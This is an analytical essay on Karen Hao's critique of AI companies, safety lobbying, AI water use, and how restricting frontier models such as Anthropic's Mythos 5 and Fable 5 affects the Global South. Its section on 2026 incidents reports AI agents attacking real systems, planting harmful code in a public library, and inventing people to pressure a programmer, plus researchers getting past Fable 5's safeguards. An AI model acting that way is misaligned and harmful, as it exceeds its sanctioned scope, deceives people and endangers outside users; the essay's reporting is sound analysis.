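OpenAI's safety staff feared that GPT-3 was so good at writing code that it might rewrite its own. The company released it in June 2020 anyway, according to SuperSummary's account of *Empire of AI*. Those who wanted restriction therefore lost the argument inside OpenAI, and the commercial interest lay in release. Yet Dario Amodei, who wanted more caution, left to found Anthropic, which builds the same kind of model, as Hao's theory would predict of a doomer.

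OpenAI also stopped publishing much of how it built its models. Deck reports that the company's leaders said this was for the safety of humanity and denied that they were protecting trade secrets. Secrecy serves both purposes, so an outsider can't tell from the decision alone which mattered more.

### The Frontier Model Forum and the "China card"

In 2023 OpenAI, Microsoft, Google and Anthropic founded the Frontier Model Forum, a group that supports safety research and lobbies on AI policy. It warned that frontier models might help someone make biological or chemical weapons, or escape human control. Hao told Kuo that these warnings were "a really great way to shift Washington's attention" away from the harm AI was already doing to copyright, labour and the environment, and towards "completely theoretical risks". She said policymakers listened because they were already afraid of China getting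 such models.

This claim is right only if Washington would probably have regulated the present harms had nobody mentioned the future ones, which Hao does not show. In May 2025, when she spoke to Hendrix, Congress had passed no broad law on either kind of harm and was considering a moratorium that would have blocked state AI laws on both. By then the companies were relying less on safety than on what Hao calls the "China card", the argument that any rule on American companies helps Beijing. In her account, Silicon Valley urged the government to put export controls on chips for China and leave American companies unregulated.

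She also thinks the chip controls failed. The Chinese company DeepSeek spent about $6 million training a model that she considers equal to American ones, though that figure leaves out the company's earlier research. But the controls are a weak example of corporate self-interest, because they cost Nvidia, the American company that designs most of the chips, sales in China.

Rules on frontier models don't clearly favour their makers either. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung and Korinek, 2024) argues for strong oversight and compulsory reporting for the most advanced systems, which would bind the Forum's own members. Large companies might still welcome these duties if smaller rivals could not afford to comply. The Biden administration's diffusion rule went further and limited exports of closed frontier model weights, as Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* describes. It did not cover open weights,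 which the big closed developers would have restricted first if they had designed the rule to hurt their competitors.

### Interest and evidence

Suppose that Hao is right and the companies do profit from warnings about AI. Whether the warnings are true is a separate matter, and Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, shows why. Let $D$ mean that a model is dangerous and $W$ that its maker warns of danger. Then

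$$\frac{P(D\mid W)}{P(\text{not }D\mid W)}=\frac{P(W\mid D)}{P(W\mid\text{not }D)}\times\frac{P(D)}{P(\text{not }D)}$$

Someone who puts the chance of danger at 20 per cent (odds of 1 to 4) would raise it to 50 per cent after a warning from a disinterested expert who is four times as likely to warn when the danger is real as when it isn't. A warning from a company that would issue it either way is worthless as evidence, so the estimate would stay at 20 per cent rather than fall. A warning would lower the estimate only if companies warned more often about harmless models than about dangerous ones, and Hao does not argue that.

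The public therefore needs evidence from people with nothing to gain, and on this issue Hao's point about the control of knowledge is stronger than her point about motives. If most experts work for the companies, and the companies decide what outsiders may test, such evidence will be scarce, which strengthens Birhane's case for independent audits.

Hao's claim about doomers is also too general. Eliezer Yudkowsky, perhaps the best known of them, wrote in Time in 2023 that large training runs should stop worldwide and indefinitely, with no exception for any government. That would stop his own side too. Hao interviewed about 260 people for the book, and about half had worked for OpenAI or other technology companies. Someone who thinks nobody should build AGI is unlikely to take a job building it, so a reporter interviewing their staff will mostly meet doomers who trust themselves with it. Probably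 the same few powerful states would have to enforce a worldwide halt, so poorer countries would still have reason to ask who decides, even under Yudkowsky's proposal.

### The water figures

Andy Masley, one of Hao's critics, runs an organisation in Washington for effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited money. Hao might have questioned his motives, since the movement has supplied many of the doomers. In *Empire of AI is wildly misleading about AI water use*, published in November 2025, Masley (2025) challenged her book's claim that a data centre Google had proposed for Cerrillos, in Chile, could use more than a thousand times as much water as the town's 88,000 residents. For the claim to be true, each resident would have had to use less than a fifth of a litre a day.

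Hao and a Chilean colleague found that a government document had labelled cubic metres as litres, understating the town's water use by a factor of a thousand. Hao (2025) published the correction that December. The data centre could have used 5.33 billion litres a year, about 1.05 times the town's 5.10 billion. She also corrected a forecast that AI would "consume" up to 1.7 trillion gallons of water a year by 2027. That figure was for water withdrawn, and according to the study behind it, only about a tenth would evaporate. Masley praised her for both corrections.

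Hao and Masley still disagree about Cerrillos. Masley thinks Google would have used closer to a fifth as much water as the town, because companies apply for more than they need. Hao kept Google's maximum because researchers haven't agreed on how much to discount such figures, and because companies sometimes ask for more later, as Amazon did in Spain. Even Masley's estimate is a lot of water to request during a long drought. Google dropped the plan after a court told it to reconsider the effects of climate change on the aquifer, according to WIRED (2025). With the corrected figure, the case is a dispute over a large industrial user rather than plunder, which makes it a weaker basis for a comparison with colonialism.

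### Hao's advice to the Global South

In an interview with the AI Now Institute before India's AI summit of February 2026, Hao objected to calling poor countries "data rich". She said the phrase encourages them to offer data, minerals and labour in return for "a seat at the table", which strengthens the countries that already set the agenda. She understands why governments make this offer, since colonial rule left many of them with little else to give. She also returned to the fear of rogue AI, which she thinks companies use to justify "supreme control" by arguing that humanity might not survive if the technology reached a "bad actor".

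The interview took place before Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview and before the American order of June 2026, and Hao does not mention any restricted model. Her argument suggests that she would distrust a company's reasons for withholding one. It would be harder to apply to the June order, because the state imposed the order and it hurt American companies. Lawfare reports that the order reduced trust in them abroad, and that a Japanese laboratory advertised its own model as free of the risk of export controls.

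Hao also doesn't want poor countries to have more of the large models. She thinks every country except the United States and China should build small models for its own needs, as the African research communities Masakhane and Deep Learning Indaba do, instead of trying to copy the large ones. A country that took this advice would lose less when an American company or the US government cut off access. It would still need the early warning that Nugraha asked for, because its banks use the same operating systems as banks everywhere else, and a large model in California can find the flaws in those systems.

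## Does restricting access protect the Global South or exclude it?

A government that takes Hao's advice and builds its own small models still has to judge how dangerous the large ones are. In 2025 Hao called the risks that big developers warned about, weapons and loss of human control, "completely theoretical". A year later, safety tests at two institutions went wrong in ways that make that claim hard to defend for loss of control.

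### The incidents of 2026

In September 2026 Anthropic assessed four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity exercises. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left the models connected to the internet. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 put harmful code in a public software library, and 15 outside systems installed it. Anthropic had said in July that its models mistook the real internet for part of the simulation. When Anthropic replayed the episode with stronger signs that the systems were real, Mythos 5 still attacked and stopped only when the evidence was unmistakable. Anthropic now calls the behaviour reckless. It found no sign that the models had goals beyond the exercise or tried to evade oversight.

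The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, had a similar incident in July, during a test in which it had deliberately switched on internet access and switched off the usual safety filters. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of the test. In ten of them, an AI agent acted against real people or organisations. Mythos 5, which took part in 43 runs, was the agent in nine of those ten. In the worst case, an agent invented several people to press a programmer into accepting harmful code. The programmer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm. Nobody had told the agent to deceive anyone, and AISI writes that this kind of deception had until recently been "largely theoretical". In October, the institute reported that telling the model its target was a real, unrelated person did not make it attack less often.

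These incidents are good evidence that a model can do serious things its operators never intended. They are much weaker evidence that AI could wipe out humanity, and they have no bearing on biological weapons, the other danger the developers had raised. The conditions were also unusual, since some of the tasks were impossible as set.

The incidents also complicate the case for restricting access. Mythos 5 was already a restricted model, and the people who lost control of it were testing it for safety, so a ban on public release would have prevented neither incident. Anyone in Lagos or Lima can install code from a public software library, so the risk extended to people who had no access to the model and no say in how laboratories test it.

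### African arguments about safety

Some African researchers took advanced AI seriously well before these incidents. In *Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI*, Abungu, Iradukunda and colleagues (2024) expected that within five to ten years, AI systems would be able to do economically valuable work at least as well as people. They gave six reasons for concern about such systems: economic decline, deadlier wars, lasting dictatorship, mass manipulation, the further subordination of local cultures, and AI that escapes human control and kills many people, possibly everyone.

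Their economic argument starts with the many poorer countries that have grown by selling cheap labour, in factories and more recently in call centres and IT services. If AI does this work for less, companies in rich countries can bring it home. The poorer countries then lose export income, and the gains go mostly to the countries that build the AI. AI would also worsen the existing dangers of war and dictatorship. Africa had around 31 armed conflicts involving states in 2020.

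Restricting access would help with some of these dangers and could aggravate others. Keeping a powerful model from a militia or a secret police force protects the people under their control. Such a restriction doesn't help a call-centre worker in Manila, whose job may disappear as soon as an employer in London can use the model. If the Philippines can't use it, the country loses those wages without gaining the tool. Abungu and colleagues ask for influence over how companies develop such systems, which is a different demand from wider or narrower access.

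Abungu also contributed to a more practical plan. Segun, Adams and colleagues (2025), in *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety*, found that only 26.8 per cent of the states they measured had done anything concrete about the safety, accuracy or reliability of AI. No African country had an AI safety institute. They propose five steps:

- policy that puts first the human rights of the people most exposed to AI's social and economic harms
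- an African AI safety institute
- public education about AI
- an early-warning system, with tests of AI models in more than 25 African languages
- a yearly forum on AI safety and security at the level of the African Union (AU), the continent's intergovernmental body.

The plan does not call for frontier models. Some of the dangers it addresses don't require such advanced technology. Segun and colleagues describe doctored audio clips and automated accounts that spread false stories during Kenya's 2022 election and worsened ethnic tensions.

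In *Why the Global AI Safety Agenda Cannot See African Harms* (2026), Liz Orembo of Research ICT Africa separates model risks, such as helping someone make a weapon, from deployment risks, which arise when an institution uses a system on people. Orembo thinks the international safety agenda mostly misses deployment risks. For example, credit-scoring software may shut out workers without formal payslips, and a welfare system may offer no way to appeal. A UN scientific panel reported that translation systems had rendered "antibiotics" as "insecticides". A model could pass every frontier safety test and still make that mistake, because the tests seldom include the language involved.

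This is close to the distinction between technical and social safety in *Decolonial AI*, but Orembo also explains why rules that work in one place can fail in another. A requirement to publish a safety report works where journalists will read the report, regulators can act on it and courts will hear complaints, but it may change nothing where these institutions are weak. Orembo calls model risks "legitimate concerns", so the disagreement is about which other risks to include and who gathers the evidence.

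That evidence depends partly on access. The safety institutes that test frontier models before release rely on voluntary arrangements with the companies, and few Southern countries, Kenya among them, belong to the institutes' network. An African institute would need similar arrangements to check how an imported model behaves in Hausa or Amharic, but the company would not have to release the model to everybody.

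### The order of June 2026

The strongest test of the colonial reading is a US order that shut off two frontier models in June 2026. Anthropic had released them on 9 June as two versions of one system. It gave Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, to a small group of partners for defensive security work, and released Fable 5, which has strong filters against hacking, to the public. On 12 June Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, ordered the company to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, including its own foreign staff in the United States.

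Lutnick's stated reason for the order was that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters story based on a copy of the letter. Officials had learned that researchers at Amazon could get past some of Fable 5's safeguards and make it find software flaws. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), many weaker models could find the same flaws, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot. Anthropic stood to benefit from that finding, but if it is right, the order withheld very little that Chinese or Russian spies couldn't get from other models.

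Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it turned both models off for everyone, including Americans. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), it objected that the same standard would stop nearly all new releases in the industry. It accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent process set out in law.

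On 26 June Lutnick let certain "trusted partners" and their foreign employees use Mythos 5 again. Anthropic described the partners as American organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. According to Fortune (2026), Lutnick wrote that officials had worked with Anthropic to ensure the model's "alignment" with American interests. Anthropic added a filter that blocks the Amazon technique in over 99 per cent of cases but also blocks harmless coding requests more often. It also promised the US government earlier access to future models for testing.

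The order's legal basis was also unusual. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's analysis, explains that the department had never before treated an AI model itself as controlled technology. The department's published opinions had also held for years that using software over the internet is not an export. The order covered all foreigners worldwide, but the rule it partly relied on concerns military intelligence in particular countries. An Anthropic customer with staff in Canada sued to overturn the order.

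### Who bore the cost

Several features of the episode fit the colonial reading, in which an imperial power sets the rules and decides who is trustworthy. One government cut off the rest of the world within hours, and people outside the United States could not take part in the decision or appeal it. American organisations then regained access to the stronger model first, while Anthropic was still negotiating with the government over its foreign partners.

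The people the order hurt fit the reading less well. Britain, once the largest colonial power, asked for an exemption and did not get one, according to DW's *US curbs Anthropic AI access, raising global concerns* (2026). French President Emmanuel Macron said France would not buy models that someone could switch off overnight. Americans lost access too, and the company that supposedly profits from restriction fought the order.

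The US government may also have had a domestic motive. The Trump administration had been fighting Anthropic since the company refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Dean Ball, a former adviser to the administration, could not tell whether the order was an attack on Anthropic or extreme caution about national security. Others blamed Anthropic's own warnings. Peter Girnus, a cybersecurity researcher, wrote that a company that keeps presenting its product as a weapon should expect a government to believe it eventually. Hao argues that talk of danger helps companies keep control, but in this case it helped the government take control away from Anthropic.

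Countries facing the same exclusion could still differ greatly in their ability to cope with it. The German economist Clemens Fuest, whom DW cites, estimates that the United States has 75 per cent of the world's AI infrastructure, China 15 per cent and Europe under 5 per cent. That leaves between 5 and 10 per cent for everyone else, including India and all of Africa and Latin America.

The practical loss was small, because Fable 5 had been public for only three days. Yasmine Abdillahi of the Atlantic Council, a US think tank, therefore reads the order as a warning to African governments about dependence rather than an act aimed at them. She compares it to the 1990s, when the United States treated strong encryption as a munition and American companies sold weakened security products abroad. The European Union won relief for its members first, and African states benefited later from a settlement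 others had negotiated. She fears a similar arrangement for AI, with full models for Americans and weaker ones for foreigners.

### What India asked for

India, Anthropic's second-largest market, had more at stake. On 11 June Tata Consultancy Services had announced that it would train 50,000 employees to use Claude. The Next Web's *Anthropic's model shutdown just handed India's sovereign AI movement its strongest argument* describes the reaction. The investor Mohandas Pai called for a national AI fund of 500 billion rupees (about $5 billion) a year, nearly five times the entire budget of the government's existing AI programme. Sridhar Vembu, who founded the software company Zoho, wanted India to use smaller and open models, including Chinese ones. Hemant Mohapatra, a venture capitalist, doubted that money was the main obstacle and pointed to talent and computing power. The Free Press Journal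 reported that the government had asked its policy institute, Niti Aayog, to find the gaps in India's AI strategy.

Prime Minister Narendra Modi raised the matter at the G7 summit in France on 17 June. He called for "broad and inclusive" access, arguing that no country is secure online unless all are. But in the text published on his official website, PMIndia, he asked for access for "democratic nations". That would require the United States to widen the trusted circle to include India, rather than abolish it, and would still exclude much of the Global South.

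Indian companies had made a similar request in April, when Anthropic was withholding the earlier Mythos Preview. Bloomberg's *Nervous Indian Fintechs Push Anthropic for Access to Mythos* (2026) reports that One97, Razorpay and Pine Labs, all large financial technology firms, wanted to test their own systems with it. Under restricted access, a partner such as Microsoft can use the model to find and fix a flaw in Windows, which makes Indian users safer once they install the update. But Microsoft will not look for flaws in Razorpay's payment code. If attackers later get an equally capable model, the easiest targets will be firms that wrote their own software and could not test it with the model.

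American officials later assured India that they would not cut off access to AI technology once they had provided it, Indian official S. Krishnan told reporters at a summit on technology supply chains. Krishnan still wanted three or four reliable suppliers for a variety of technologies, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Assures India AI Access Won't Be Cut Off*. The promise does not cover models that India has yet to receive, and a smaller country would struggle to obtain even that much. Abdillahi therefore wants African states to bargain together through the AU. Building their own capacity could take five to ten years, and requiring American companies to host models locally would help little, since American law applies to those companies wherever their servers are.

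### Whether open models are the remedy

Vembu's suggestion has one clear advantage over any diplomatic assurance, because nobody can recall a downloaded model. Abdillahi objects that relying on Chinese suppliers would only replace one foreign dependency with another, and that their models carry content controls that suit the Chinese state. The objection about dependency is stronger for Chinese cloud services than for open weights. Beijing could stop the release of new models, but an Indian hospital could keep running the one it had, and its engineers could retrain it. The hospital would still need chips, which American export controls may cover.

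The permanence of open weights is also their main danger. Anthropic could add a filter to Fable 5 within weeks because the model runs on servers that Anthropic or its partners control. If it had published the weights, anyone could have kept using the old version. The people most exposed to a stolen or misused model might well live in countries with few security specialists, so open weights are not automatically better for the Global South.

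Developers can try to avoid the choice by leaving dangerous knowledge out of a model's training data. AISI tested such filtering on open-weight models of proteins and found it effective and selective, "but not necessarily durable against fine-tuning", meaning further training on new data. Someone with the missing material and enough skill could train the model on it. Filtering still makes misuse harder, and it deters amateurs more than states.

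How much filtering harms poorer countries depends on the subject. Hardly any clinic needs a model that can explain how to make a virus more dangerous, so removing that knowledge protects people and deprives them of little. Hacking is a harder case because defenders use the same skill to find weaknesses in their own systems. A thoroughly filtered model would be of little use to Razorpay for the task that led it to request Mythos. Supervised access to a strong closed model would serve the company better for that task than a weakened open one.

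Openness helps most with the harms that Orembo describes. Researchers in Kenya can test an open translation model on medical instructions, publish its mistakes and retrain it without a foreign company's permission. They can do this without the most capable model in the world, but they also need recordings, text, computing power and salaries, which releasing a model's weights doesn't provide.

### The UN dialogue of July 2026

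Southern representatives raised concerns about control over evidence at the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance, held in Geneva in July 2026. Orembo reports that participants in the safety session discussed making national rules compatible and spent little time on what safety means. A delegate from Pakistan complained that a small group of countries and companies was writing the standards. South Africa's delegate wanted frameworks that reflect conditions in developing countries. Costa Rica's science minister observed that evidence about AI's risks is concentrated in the same places as AI infrastructure.

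Orembo wants African governments to arrive at the next round, in New York, with evidence of their own. She proposes a regional safety institute under the African Union, because few of the continent's 54 countries could staff one alone, and wants international safety tests to include African languages. Civil society groups would have a formal role, since they often hear of harm long before it appears in an official report. The institute could also examine a restricted model on behalf of countries that cannot use it, if the company that owns the model gave it access.
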